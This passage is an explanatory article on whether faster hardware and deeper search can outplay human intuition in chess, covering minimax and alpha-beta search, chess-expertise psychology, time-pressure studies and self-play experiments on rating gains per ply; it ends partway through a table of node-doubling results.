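# Faster hardware, machine search and expert intuition in games

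## What is being compared when search speed is set against intuition?

Computer programs choose moves in board games mostly by searching, which means working through possible moves and the replies to them to see where they lead. Strong human players search a little but otherwise rely on intuition, a fast judgement of a position or move that draws on learned patterns instead of working through the continuations one by one. Programs search far faster than people, and computers have kept getting faster, so chess players and computer scientists have argued for decades about how far speed can improve a machine's play. Most of the evidence comes from chess and Go, because in those games researchers can measure playing strength, search speed and software separately.

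The best-known contrast dates from 1997, when IBM's chess machine Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov over six games. IBM claimed on its website, in a passage that Lancaster University reproduces, that Deep Blue could examine up to 200 million positions a second and Kasparov up to three. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, put the human figure at two a second. Seirawan, Simon and Munakata (1997), in *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue*, gave the machine about 18 billion positions in the three minutes a player has on average for a move, or 100 million a second, and thought that a human almost certainly never looks at more than 1,000 branches. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, cited an experiment by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot in which a chess master, thinking aloud, considered 44 positions in all. On any of these counts, the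 machine examined more than ten million positions for every one the human did.

With that lead in speed, Deep Blue beat Kasparov only narrowly, 3.5 points to 2.5. A year earlier, at about half the speed, it had scored only two points out of six against him, according to Regan in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*. So, at least against that program, whatever Kasparov had in place of speed made up for a factor of ten million or more in positions examined.

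### A game tree small enough to work by hand

Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, laid out the scheme that most chess programs have followed since. It starts from the game tree, whose root is the position on the board and whose branches are legal moves. Each position the search examines is a node, so search speed is usually measured in nodes per second. A ply is one move by one player, so a move by White and a reply by Black make two plies. The branching factor is the average number of moves a player must consider at each position. Marsland (1986), in *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning*, puts it at about 35 for chess.

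In principle a machine could follow every line to the end of the game and play perfectly. Shannon assumed about 30 legal moves in each position and games of 40 moves, and estimated that there are 10^120 lines of play. A machine that calculated one line every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

The program therefore has to stop somewhere and score the position using a rule called the evaluation function. Shannon's illustrative version counts 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or a knight and 1 for a pawn. It takes off half a point for each weak pawn (doubled, backward or isolated), adds a tenth of a point for each legal move available, and subtracts the opponent's total. If White has a rook where Black has a knight, one more weak pawn than Black, and five more legal moves, the score is 5 − 3 − 0.5 + 0.5, or +2 for White. Shannon called the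 smaller weights rough estimates. He also warned that such a formula only makes sense in quiet positions, since halfway through an exchange of queens it would show one side a whole queen ahead.

Minimax carries these scores back to the current move, on the assumption that each side picks what is best for itself. Marsland illustrates it with a tree three plies deep, with two moves available at each turn. Suppose White must choose between moves A and B. Black replies, White moves again, and the evaluation function scores the eight resulting positions from White's point of view.

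| White's move | Black's reply | Scores after White's next move | Best for White |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A1 | 5 or 4 | 5 |
| A | A2 | 6 or 1 | 6 |
| B | B1 | 9 or 7 | 9 |
| B | B2 | 3 or 2 | 3 |

The last column shows the higher score in each row, which White will take if the game reaches that row. Black chooses the row with the lower value, which is 5 if White began with A and 3 if White began with B. White therefore plays A, and the position is worth 5. Black will never choose the row that contains the 9, the highest score in the table.

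Alpha-beta search reaches the same answer with less work by skipping lines that cannot change the choice of move. In the table, row A1 comes out at 5, so Black can hold White to 5 after move A. The first score in row A2 is 6, so White could get at least 6 there, and Black would prefer A1. The search therefore skips the last score in row A2 (the 1). It examines all four positions after move B, for a total of seven out of eight.

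The search skipped only one position in eight because it examined the rows in a poor order. Had it looked at B2 before B1, it would have found that Black can hold White to 3 after move B. White can already get 5 from move A, so the search could have rejected B without examining either position in row B1. It would then have scored five of the eight positions, which is the minimum for a tree of this shape. If every node has W moves and the tree is D plies deep, a search that always tries the best move first must still score W^⌈D/2⌉ + W^⌊D/2⌋ − 1 end positions, where the first pair of brackets rounds D/2 up and the second rounds it down. Here W is 2 and D is 3, so the total is 4 + 2 − 1 = 5. Marsland credits Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore with the neatest proof of this formula.

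In chess, with 35 moves at every node, a tree six plies deep has about 1.8 billion end positions, and a perfectly ordered alpha-beta search needs to score fewer than 86,000 of them. At twelve plies, a machine searching Deep Blue's 200 million positions a second would take more than five centuries to search the full tree, but about 18 seconds with a perfectly ordered alpha-beta search. No program orders its moves perfectly, but as a rule of thumb alpha-beta search reduces the number of positions to about its square root, which roughly doubles the depth a program can reach at a given speed. Regan puts the effective branching factor, the factor that remains after pruning, at about 6 when a chess program relies on alpha-beta cut-offs alone.

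Current programs narrow the search much further. The developers of Stockfish, a leading open-source chess program, report that it reaches an effective branching factor of about 1.5 at high depths by using rules of thumb to discard more than 90% of the moves. Unlike alpha-beta's cut-offs, these rules can be wrong, and the developers accept that Stockfish sometimes misses a short checkmate that a plain minimax search would find at a lower depth.

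The contrast between speed and intuition is complicated because a searching program also needs something like judgement, both to score positions it will not search further and to decide which moves to search at all. A human master does both by recognition. Shannon described the master as seeing a likeness to some familiar situation, which then directs the calculation towards lines with a better chance of success. For the machine, he proposed a formula that would rank moves by how forcing they are, with checks and captures near the top. Deep Blue and Kasparov therefore both combined search with judgement. Deep Blue searched vastly more positions, using judgement that programmers had written down as formulas, while Kasparov relied on what he had learned from playing and study to guide a tiny search.

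### Measuring strength

To say how much speed is worth, one needs a scale for playing strength. Chess uses the Elo rating, on which the difference between two players predicts the score between them. If one player is rated D points above another, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. For a difference of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is 0.562, and the stronger player should score 1/1.562, or 64%. For 200 points the expected score is 1/1.316, or 76%. For 400 points it is 1/1.1, or 91%. The international chess federation, FIDE (2023), works from a printed table based on a slightly different curve, which agrees at 100 and 200 points and gives 92% at 400.

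An expected score counts a draw as half a win, so it is different from the chance of winning. A player who scores 64% over a hundred games may have won 64 and lost 36, or won 28 and drawn the other 72. The distinction matters for modern programs because they mostly draw with each other. Stockfish's developers give the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws, which they call a convincing win. The score is only 58.5%, which corresponds to a rating gap of about 60 points under the formula.

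Regan says that on the human scale, 2200 is the informal threshold for a master and 2500 is a requirement for the grandmaster title. Magnus Carlsen reached 2882 in 2014, above Kasparov's peak of 2851. Programs now have ratings far above 3000, but these should be read with some caution. The scale defines only the differences between ratings, so somebody has to choose a reference point, and ratings from two groups of players are comparable only if the groups have played each other. Regan counts no more than a few hundred notable games between humans and computers under tournament conditions in forty years. Stockfish's developers think it is almost impossible to place their program on the human scale, because a human would first have to get at least a handful of wins and draws against it.

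### Three questions in one

People who ask whether faster hardware will overcome expert intuition may be asking whether the machine's lead in speed will keep growing, whether more speed can substitute for judgement the machine lacks, or whether faster hardware can let machines learn judgement of their own.

Machines' lead in speed grows because hardware improves while human players stay about as fast as they were. Deep Blue's ancestor ChipTest, begun in 1985, examined 50,000 positions a second, according to the magazine article *So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov*. Deep Blue was 4,000 times faster. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, reported 2 to 2.5 million positions a second for each of the machine's chess chips and expected about 30 million from a new design on a finer manufacturing process. This growing lead matters little to the dispute, though. A programmer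 can use faster hardware to examine each position more thoroughly, so a program may get stronger while the number of positions it examines per second stays flat or even falls. The dispute is over whether speed can substitute for judgement and whether machines can learn judgement.

Speed can substitute for judgement when a deeper search reaches the consequences that judgement would have anticipated. If White loses a rook two plies after the position that scored 5 in the table above, a program that searches two plies deeper will detect the loss without a better evaluation function, because counting pieces is enough. But if White has a weak pawn that will lose the game in thirty moves, no feasible search gets that far, and the score has to reflect the weakness in advance. Shannon relied on the evaluation function to account for such effects, which outlast the lines the machine can calculate.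 How far speed can replace intuition therefore depends on what share of the things a master senses turn into countable gains and losses within reach of the search, and on how quickly that share rises as the search deepens.

In 1990, experts on computer chess disagreed about whether faster, deeper search alone could produce a world champion. Hans Berliner, whose team built the chess machine HiTech, ran extensive experiments in which programs played against themselves. As Regan recounts, Berliner's team concluded that small increases in depth could not overcome a gap in knowledge once it had opened, and that deeper search with the same knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. The builders of Deep Thought, the machine between ChipTest and Deep Blue, were far more optimistic. In *A Grandmaster Chess Machine*, Hsu, Anantharaman, Campbell and colleagues (1990) planned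 a thousandfold increase in speed, to about a billion positions a second, and wrote that this alone might well make the machine stronger than any human in history.

Deep Blue's victory did not decide between search speed and intuition, because the machine ran at a fifth of its planned speed or less and its designers had also added chess knowledge. In the article by Seirawan and colleagues, Yasser Seirawan, a grandmaster, credited brute calculation and thought the human's defeat inevitable sooner or later, while Herbert Simon and Toshinori Munakata, both computer scientists, argued that "speed alone cannot solve complex problems". They reasoned that, with four or five moves per node left after pruning, doubling the speed between the two matches gained Deep Blue half a ply at best. Grandmasters still noticed a change in the quality of its play, so Simon and Munakata concluded that the improvement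 must have come mostly from knowledge. Their arithmetic is sound, but the premise about quality has thin support, since it rests on the impressions of spectators at a six-game match. The argument also concerns a single doubling, so it does not show what a thousandfold increase would do.

Learning changes how the hardware is used. A machine that substitutes speed for judgement does its computation during the game, afresh for every move; this is inference compute. A machine that learns does most of its computation once, beforehand, to produce an evaluation function or a way to identify promising moves; this is training compute. In 1950 Shannon wrote that the chief weakness of his design was that the machine would not learn from its mistakes. He suggested a higher-level program that would adjust the weights in the evaluation function according to the results of games, though he thought the methods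 then known were impractical. By the end of that decade Arthur Samuel had a checkers program that improved in this way. Deep Blue, by IBM's own description, was not a learning system. Simon and Munakata concluded that programmers could not go on supplying patterns by hand, and that machines would have to learn them from published games and from their own analysis.

Stockfish now scores positions with a neural network. Its developers train the network on graphics processors, and the finished network evaluates a position in less than a microsecond on an ordinary processor, inside an alpha-beta search. Faster hardware therefore helps such a program both in training and during play. So a person can consistently hold both that no amount of search would have made up for Deep Blue's missing judgement and that faster hardware will let machines outplay the experts.

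## What do expert players do in place of fast search?

Psychologists have studied this mostly in chess players. In *Expertise in Chess*, Gobet and Charness (2006) compare the role of chess in their field to that of the fruit fly in biology.

This research goes back to Adriaan de Groot, whose count of 44 positions Shannon cited. De Groot showed players an unfamiliar position, asked them to think aloud until they chose a move, and used what they said to work out which moves they had considered. He mainly compared five grandmasters with five strong amateurs. Gobet's *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* reports that the world-class players turned to the promising moves much earlier than the weaker players did, but did not consider many more moves. Even the grandmasters seldom looked at more than 100 continuations. De Groot judged that Max Euwe, a world champion,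 understood more of a position after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

Thinking aloud gives only a rough count, since nobody can report every move that crosses their mind, and comparing five players with five others would miss a moderate difference. The psychologist Dennis Holding argued that the experiment was too weak to detect the differences that exist, according to a chess.com article, *The Cognitive Psychology of Chess*. The contrast with machines still holds, because the players would have had to leave millions of positions out of their reports to close the gap. The same article describes a 1990 study of tactical positions by Pertti Saariluoma, in which masters rated 2200 looked at 52 positions on average, while international masters and grandmasters looked at 23. So the best players may sometimes search less than players a class below them.

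### Memory for real and scrambled positions

In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon tested three chess players: a master, a good club player and a beginner. Each saw a position for five seconds and then tried to rebuild it on an empty board. When the position came from the middle of a real game, the master replaced about 16 pieces correctly, the club player about 8 and the beginner about 4. When the experimenters scattered the pieces at random, the master did no better than the others. Masters therefore remember arrangements of the kind that arise in play, but do not have better memories in general.

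The experiment tested only one player at each level, so its exact numbers mean little, but many later experiments found the same large advantage on real positions. The result for random positions had to be corrected in 1996, when Fernand Gobet and Simon pooled the published studies and found that stronger players kept a small advantage there too. This is only a small problem for the theory, since someone who knows a great many patterns will find a few of them in a random arrangement by chance.

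Chase and Simon also timed the players as they put the pieces back on the board. The players placed them in bursts, with pauses of two seconds or more in between. The pieces within a burst were usually related, in that they defended one another, stood side by side or were the same colour. Chase and Simon called each such group a chunk. When Gobet and Simon revisited the experiment in *Expert Chess Memory*, their masters used substantially larger chunks than the master in the 1973 study.

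A recall test measures memory, though, and it takes a further argument to show that memory helps a master choose good moves. He might remember a position well because he understands it, without using that memory when he plays.

### How a pattern suggests a move

According to chunking theory, a player spends years of play and study storing chunks in long-term memory. A chunk is a small group of pieces on particular squares, such as a castled king behind three pawns with a bishop among them. When the player looks at a new board, the pieces near where the player is looking go through a series of tests (which piece stands here, which piece stands next to it) until they match a stored chunk or fail to. This takes a fraction of a second and no deliberate effort.

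The player also associates the chunk with information, including moves that have been worth considering when those pieces stood that way. If the chunk contains an open file, for example, the player may think of putting a rook on it. The player then imagines the position after that move and recognises patterns there too. Players therefore use recognition at every step of the search, both to find the next move and to judge the position at the end of a line.

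The original theory had two weaknesses. Its chunks often held only a few pieces, and so few pieces rarely determine the right move. Masters could also recall several boards shown one after another, which a handful of chunks in short-term memory should not allow. Gobet and Simon addressed both weaknesses with template theory, in which chunks that a player meets very often grow into larger structures called templates. A template has a fixed core and slots that the player can quickly fill with whatever varies from game to game. For example, a template for a familiar opening might fix the pawns in the centre and leave a slot for the square of one knight.

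*A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving* (Gobet, 1997) proposes that templates help search in three ways. They let a player store information in long-term memory quickly. They let the player search through templates as well as moves, and so move in thought from one type of position to another. They also make up for details that fade from the imagined board as a line gets longer.

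Gobet turned this into a computer model called SEARCH. In the model, patterns make it easier to search deeper, because moves come to mind automatically, but they also make deep search less necessary, because the player can judge a position early. In simulations the first effect was larger, and average depth rose with skill according to a power law. With a memory of 150,000 chunks, which Gobet took to approximate a grandmaster, templates generated 62% of the moves the model considered, chunks 23% and general rules of thumb 15%. Nobody has measured these percentages in an actual grandmaster.

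Estimates of how many patterns a master knows also rest on simulation. In 1973 Simon and Kevin Gilmartin wrote a program that memorised patterns and tested it on the five-second recall task. They extrapolated from its scores that it would need between 10,000 and 100,000 patterns to match a master. The often-quoted figure of 50,000 lies within that range. *Chess as a Behavioral Model* (2013), a review of a book on blindfold chess, gives 50,000 to 100,000 features of positions, each with an associated response.

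All these numbers depend on what counts as one pattern, and the larger chunks in the later experiment show how much that can vary. Learning a number of patterns of this order is at least humanly possible, since a player would need to learn about 14 a day to reach 50,000 in ten years.

### Recognition, look-ahead or know-how

Simon held that intuition is nothing other than recognition. A cue in the position prompts the expert to recall information stored in memory, and that information supplies the answer. On this view, a grandmaster's instant judgement is not mysterious and could in principle be programmed.

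Holding disagreed. He took computers as his model and argued that a player's skill rests on search, general knowledge and the ability to evaluate positions. His best evidence was a 1982 experiment with R. I. Reynolds. They tested players of different strengths on positions with the pieces placed more or less at random, so that familiar patterns should have been scarce. The stronger players remembered these positions no better than the weaker ones but chose better moves after studying them, so something other than recognising the position must have helped them.

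Gobet and Simon (1998) replied in *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible* that pattern recognition and search work together. A strange position can lead to familiar ones after a few moves, and a player who recognises those will analyse better. This is a fair answer, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since almost any success at look-ahead can then be attributed to recognising later positions. The two sides now disagree mostly about how much recognition and search each contribute.

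The Berkeley philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer there, disagreed with Simon and Holding that expert thought consists of operations a programmer could write down. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), they described how people learn in stages. A beginner at chess follows explicit rules, such as the table of piece values. An expert has met so many situations that a new one brings the appropriate response to mind without the expert applying rules or first breaking the position into features. They accepted that experts deliberate when they have time, but thought this deliberation mostly tests an intuition the expert already has.

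The Dreyfus brothers had Julio Kaplan, an international master, play a series of games at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master while adding up numbers he heard at about one a second. Kaplan still more than held his own. The brothers concluded that conscious analysis could have had little part in his play, because the adding left him almost no attention for it.

This experiment is weak evidence. It had one subject, his opponent was already weaker, and he played no matching series without the adding to show how much the distraction hurt his play. Even without the adding, five seconds leave little time for analysis.

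Adding numbers may also occupy a part of the mind that chess doesn't need. In 1996 Trevor Robbins and colleagues distracted chess players in several ways while they chose moves in tactical positions. Occupying the players' inner speech did no harm. Tapping a pattern on a keypad, which competes for spatial memory, made their choices worse, and so did producing random letters or numbers, which demands continuous attention. Strong players suffered as much as weak ones, though they should have suffered less if they played purely by intuition.

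Even a well-controlled version of the Kaplan test could not settle the disagreement between the Dreyfus brothers and Simon, because both sides expected a master to play well without conscious analysis. They disagreed about whether the unconscious process works by matching stored fragments of positions. According to *Chess as a Behavioral Model*, masters playing blindfold consistently deny that they picture wooden pieces and say they simply know where each piece is. These reports are evidence against a literal photograph in the mind, but they are consistent with both accounts. Neural networks have since complicated the argument because they judge positions without hand-written rules.

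### What happens when the clock runs faster

Simon and Holding's disagreement is partly testable. Recognition is fast and search is slow, so giving a player much less time should hurt search more. Several groups have studied how much of their strength players keep under such time limits.

In an early comparison from 1988, Roberta Calderwood, Gary Klein and Beth Crandall found that moves in speed chess were only slightly worse than moves in normal chess. But two grandmasters had rated the moves by eye, and their ratings did not distinguish masters from ordinary club players even in the slow games. Ratings that did not reflect such a large difference in skill would probably not reflect the effect of the clock either.

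Gobet and Simon (1996) studied Garry Kasparov's matches against national teams, in which he played four to eight strong opponents at once and so had far less time than usual for each move. With four later matches included, Gobet gives Kasparov's median performance as 2682, with the middle half of the results spanning about 200 points. The median was roughly 100 points below his ordinary rating, a drop that Gobet and Simon considered slight.

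In *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007) doubted that Kasparov would have considered a loss of 100 rating points small, because it would have taken him from first in the world to about tenth. The evidence also comes from only one player, and his opponents were weaker than those he usually met.

*The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (Burns, 2004) covered many more players. It compared their ordinary ratings with their results in three samples of blitz tournaments, in which each player has five minutes for the whole game. Blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variance in ratings (a correlation of 0.9), although the players had less than 5% of the normal time.

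This figure does not measure how much worse people play when they have less time to think. If every player lost exactly 300 points when the clock sped up, their order would stay the same and the correlation would be perfect. Burns showed that people who are good at slow chess are mostly good at fast chess, which one would expect if recognition decides both, but also if good searchers search well at any speed.

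Burns also predicted that less time would narrow the gap between stronger and weaker players, but less so at higher levels, where players depend more on fast processes. His data fit this prediction. Van Harreveld and colleagues then found that differences in skill predicted results less well as time limits got shorter, both on an online chess server and in world championship matches. They concluded that slow processes matter at least as much to strong players as to weak ones. An alternative explanation is that fast games bring more accidents, such as losing on time in a won position, and accidents make any result harder to predict regardless of how the players think.

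Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst (2003) avoided part of this problem by counting errors instead of results. They took games from six editions of a Monaco tournament where leading grandmasters played both rapid chess, at less than 30 seconds a move, and blindfold chess, at about the same speed. They compared these with slow games between the same players, at about three minutes a move. They checked every move with a strong chess program and counted it as a blunder if the program scored it at least a pawn and a half below the best move.

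| Condition | Time per move | Blunders per 1,000 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | about 3 minutes | 5.02 |
| Rapid | under 30 seconds | 6.85 |
| Blindfold | about the same as rapid | 7.63 |

Slow games had significantly fewer blunders than rapid or blindfold games. The difference between rapid and blindfold games was too small to be sure of, although it was substantial in the 2002 to 2007 editions of the tournament. In 40-move games, each player would blunder about once in every five slow games and rather more than once in every four rapid games.

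Chabris and Hearst took this as evidence that looking ahead matters more than Chase and Simon had claimed. Gobet drew the opposite conclusion because the players made only 36.5% more blunders with less than a sixth of the time. He argued that they should have done much worse if search were the key to their strength. He added that the statistical test treated moves as independent, although one blunder may well lead to another, and that counting blunders misses the small errors by which grandmasters usually lose.

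These last two criticisms are sound, but the main one has a gap. Search trees grow exponentially, so a large cut in time reduces depth only slightly. A player who considers two or three replies at each step and has a sixth of the time loses about two plies, so a player who relied entirely on search would not collapse either. Telling the two theories apart would require knowing how many extra blunders each predicts, and Gobet conceded that without such predictions nobody can say whether 36.5% is a lot.

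### Measuring how far people look ahead

A more direct approach is to estimate how deeply players search. Chess is too complicated for this, and most laboratory tasks are too simple for anyone to plan far ahead. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) therefore used a game of intermediate complexity, a relative of noughts and crosses in which players try to get four in a row on a 4-by-9 board. The game has about 12 million billion positions in which play can continue.

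Researchers wrote a model that searches the game tree with a simple evaluation function, and adjusted it to match a given person's moves. They used the adjusted model's search depth to estimate how far ahead that person had planned. As a check, they also used the model to predict people's response times and eye movements.

Better players planned deeper, both in the laboratory and among users of a mobile app. The app has collected far more data than any chess experiment. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* drew on a subset of almost 11 million games by 1.2 million people. In experiments that varied the time limit, players planned deeper when they had more time. In a later paper, *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, the model's average fitted setting corresponds to a search about five plies deep.

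This is the clearest evidence that skill goes with looking further ahead, and it supports Holding more than it does the strong reading of de Groot. But the depth is a setting in a model and was not observed directly, so a player who recognised a strong formation without calculating might be modelled as having calculated. The players were also new to the game and had only hours of practice, compared with a chess master's decades, so they had little chance to learn many patterns. Even so, experts at the game remembered and rebuilt positions more accurately than novices, as Chase and Simon's master had done. Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, welcomed the work as an important contribution to the debate between pattern recognition and search.

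Search depth can also rise with skill in one setting and not in another. Saariluoma's grandmasters examined fewer positions than his masters, but Guillermo Campitelli and Gobet titled their 2004 study *Adaptive expert decision making: skilled chess players search more and deeper*. "Adaptive" is probably the right word, because a grandmaster who sees the answer has no reason to go on calculating, and in a hard position he can calculate further than a weaker player.

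### The cost of lost time in rating points

Regan, an international master and computer scientist, has measured how much time pressure lowers players' performance on the Elo scale. He rates players by their moves instead of their results. Strong programs score every legal move in a position, and a statistical model compares the player's choices with those scores to find the rating at which people typically play that well. He calibrated the model on players from beginners up to Carlsen's level.

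Regan's *A Tiebreak Win and the Problem of Draws* (2018) gives preliminary results in which players lose an average of 200 to 210 rating points in playing strength when they have 25 minutes for the game plus 10 seconds a move, about a quarter of the standard time by his count. The games came from the same series of Monaco tournaments that Chabris and Hearst used. A player 200 points stronger should score 76%, which helps settle whether the extra blunders Chabris and Hearst found were a lot. At the World Rapid Championships, where players had ten minutes less, the loss was 280 to 290 points.

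Cutting the time to a quarter is two halvings, so players lost the first 200 points at about 100 per halving. They lost the next 80 over only about half a halving, as the allowance for a 60-move game, including the extra seconds, fell from 35 minutes to 25. Human players apparently lose more from each further cut.

Even so, a player rated 2800 who loses 290 points still plays at grandmaster level. Such a player keeps most of their advantage over an amateur at rapid speed, whether that advantage comes from recognition or from very quick calculation.

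Individual players can differ from the average. In the rapid games that decided the 2018 world championship, Regan measured Fabiano Caruana's play at 2575, about what the average drop would predict, and Carlsen's at 2945, above his rating in slow chess. These figures come from only three games, and Carlsen's has a margin of error of 190 points either way. Regan also acknowledged that the winner's figures are often too high when the loser puts up little resistance.

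Running short of time within a slow game weakens play more. In *Time and Difficulty*, Regan (2024) measured that players rated between 2000 and 2200 played at a level of 2175 over all their moves. On the 633 turns when they had three minutes or less left, they played at 1540, give or take 280.

When players choose how long to spend on a move, their fast moves can look stronger than their slow ones. At a world championship for children under eight, whose average rating was about 1600, moves made within ten seconds were rated at 2860 and moves that took five to ten minutes at 650. The children moved at once when the right move was obvious and thought for a long time when they were in difficulty. The gap therefore comes mostly from comparing easy positions with hard ones, as it does whenever fast and slow moves from the same game are compared, and not from thinking making the children worse.

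The only figure for blitz is less reliable and comes from a chess.com blog post, *Beyond Blitz*, which refers readers to a discussion with Regan. The blogger claims that a person with three minutes for the game plays about 700 points below the level he would reach with 90. He adds that the fast version would beat the slow one in about 2 games out of 300, but the Elo formula gives an expected score of about 5 points, so the post is not a careful source. Going from 90 minutes to three means halving the time nearly five times, so the claimed loss is about 140 points per halving, which is at least consistent with Regan's measurements of rapid play.

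## How much playing strength does faster hardware buy?

Regan's estimate of about 100 rating points per halving of thinking time comes from human games. Programs allow a much more precise test because they can play thousands of games at any speed the experimenter sets. Doubling the speed of the machine is nearly the same as giving the program twice the time. Since about 1980, experimenters have matched programs against copies of themselves that have more time, search more positions or search deeper, and converted the scores into Elo points.

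### From speed to depth

In a search with an effective branching factor of b, each extra ply multiplies the number of nodes by b. A search d plies deep therefore needs about b^d nodes, and a program that has time for N nodes reaches a depth of

d = log N / log b

Hardware that is s times faster adds log s to the top of this fraction, so the search gets log s / log b plies deeper. This gain doesn't depend on the program's original speed, so going from a thousand nodes a second to a million adds as many plies as going from a million to a billion.

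The number of extra plies a faster machine can search depends on the pruning. With 35 legal moves at every node, a perfectly ordered alpha-beta search has an effective branching factor of about √35, or 5.9, so a thousandfold speed-up adds log 1000 / log 5.9 = 3.9 plies. Ed Schröder estimated the branching factor of the program ProDeo at roughly 2, according to the Chessprogramming Wiki's *Depth*. With that branching factor, the same speed-up adds about 10 plies.

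| Effective branching factor | Extra plies from a doubling | Extra plies from a thousandfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 35 (no pruning) | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| 5.9 (perfectly ordered alpha-beta) | 0.4 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| 1.5 (Stockfish's average) | 1.7 | 17.0 |

Stockfish's average understates how much depth faster hardware adds in deep searches, because it includes the first few plies, where the number of nodes grows faster. In one search from the starting position, Stockfish 17 had examined about 631,000 nodes when it completed depth 20 and 41 million when it completed depth 40. The node count grew by a factor of only 1.23 per ply, so each doubling of speed added more than three plies.

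A ply of search depth is worth less in Stockfish than in a program that prunes less, because Stockfish abandons most lines long before they reach the stated depth. Stockfish 10 needed 338 times as many nodes as Stockfish 17 to complete depth 49, but its search was not 338 times as useful. Depth is therefore a poor way to compare programs, and most newer experiments measure gains per doubling of time or nodes.

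Suppose each extra ply adds a fixed number of rating points, e. A speed-up by a factor of s then adds e × log s / log b points. At 200 points a ply, a perfectly ordered alpha-beta program would gain about 780 points from a thousandfold speed-up, or 78 from each doubling. The experiments have mostly tested whether e is fixed.

### Matches between copies of one program

Ken Thompson ran the first of these experiments on Belle, the computer chess champion of the early 1980s. He had copies of the machine play 20-game matches, each against a copy that searched one ply deeper. The 3-ply version scored 4 out of 20 against the 4-ply version, which scored 5.5 out of 20 against the 5-ply version. Up to 8 plies, the average gain was 246 rating points per ply. In a second experiment, which Thompson published with Joe Condon in 1983, every version from 4 to 9 plies played every other, and the average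 gain was 217 rating points per ply.

These figures agreed with Monroe Newborn's suggestion that doubling a program's speed adds 100 points. Newborn had compared the speeds of different programs with their tournament results. With a branching factor of 5.5, searching one ply deeper takes almost two and a half doublings of speed, so it adds about 250 points.

Others repeated the test on their own programs over the next fifteen years. Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, collected the results:

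| Year | Program | Average gain in Elo points | Games per match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Belle | 246 per ply | 20 |
| 1983 | Belle | 217 per ply | 20 |
| 1988 | TechMate | 156 per doubling | 32 or more |
| 1990 | HiTech | 195 per ply | 16 |
| 1990 | LoTech (HiTech with less chess knowledge) | 232 per ply | 16 |
| 1994 | Zugzwang | 109 per doubling | 50 |
| 1996 | Phoenix | 228 per ply | 20 |
| 1997 | The Turk | about 200 per ply | 80 |

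None of these experiments clearly showed the gain falling as the search deepened, but most of the matches were too short to show it. If a player scores a share w of the points over n games, the standard error of w is √(w(1 − w)/n). For 14.5 points out of 20, w is 0.725 and the standard error is 0.10, so the 95% interval runs from 0.53 to 0.92. Belle's fifth ply could therefore have been worth between about 20 and 430 rating points. Heinz calculated that detecting a decline with any confidence takes at least 1,000 games per match.

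Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997), in *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess*, offered a different reason why nobody had found diminishing returns in chess. In Othello and checkers, each extra ply was known to help less than the one before, but a chess program still scored roughly 80% against a version that searched one ply less. They argued that the gains diminish in chess too, but programs searching up to 9 plies make so many errors that the effect does not show. An opponent who blunders several times a game gives the deeper program several chances to win, so it can miss some and still score 80%. According to Heinz, they also blamed the unusual length of games between copies of one program, which leaves more time for errors.

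Heinz doubted that their evidence would pass a proper statistical test. The explanation is still plausible, though. If it is right, the deeper version's score should start to fall once programs search deep enough that they rarely blunder.

Heinz's own experiment was large enough to detect this. The commercial program Fritz 6 played seven matches, each between one copy set to a certain depth and another set one ply deeper. The depths are nominal, since both copies could still extend some lines and cut others short. Haworth, in *Self-Play*, tabulated the completed results, with 3,000 games in every match:

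| Depths | Wins for the deeper copy | Draws | Losses | Score | Gain in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 56.2% | 30.5% | 13.3% | 71.5% | 159 |
| 7 against 6 | 54.8% | 35.5% | 9.7% | 72.5% | 169 |
| 8 against 7 | 48.6% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 68.8% | 137 |
| 9 against 8 | 47.8% | 41.2% | 11.1% | 68.4% | 134 |
| 10 against 9 | 41.7% | 48.4% | 9.9% | 65.9% | 115 |
| 11 against 10 | 37.5% | 50.8% | 11.7% | 62.9% | 92 |
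| 12 against 11 | 35.3% | 53.1% | 11.6% | 61.8% | 84 |

The gain from one more ply halved between 7 plies and 12. Heinz treated every game as a win or a loss, which overstates the uncertainty when many games are drawn. Haworth allowed for draws and found, with more than 99.9% confidence, that the score fell at each step from 6 to 8 to 10 to 12 plies and from 7 to 9 to 11. The results for neighbouring depths are less certain. The gains at 8 and 9 plies were too close to tell apart, and the gain at 7 plies was slightly higher than at 6.

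The Chessprogramming Wiki reproduces the objection that a sixth ply makes a 5-ply search 20% deeper, whereas a twelfth makes an 11-ply search only 9% deeper. On this view, the gain from 5 to 6 plies should be compared with the gain from 10 to 12. Fritz gained 159 points from 5 to 6 and about 176 from 10 to 12 (the sum of its last two gains), so by this standard its returns did not diminish.

The value of faster hardware is better measured by comparing the gain from one extra ply at different depths than by comparing equal percentage increases in depth. Faster hardware lets a program search more nodes in the same time, and each extra ply multiplies the number of nodes by about the same factor at any depth. One extra ply therefore requires about the same speed-up at depth 10 as at depth 5. Two extra plies at depth 10 are the same percentage increase as one at depth 5, but they require a much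 larger speed-up.

### Doubling the nodes or the time

In 2013 Kai Laskos avoided converting depth to nodes by giving one copy of the program Houdini 3 exactly twice as many nodes per move as the other.

| Nodes per move | Gain in Elo points |
|---|---|
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 303 |
| 4,000 to 8,000 | 280 |
| 8,000 to 16,000 | 237 |
| 16,000 to 32,000 | 208 |
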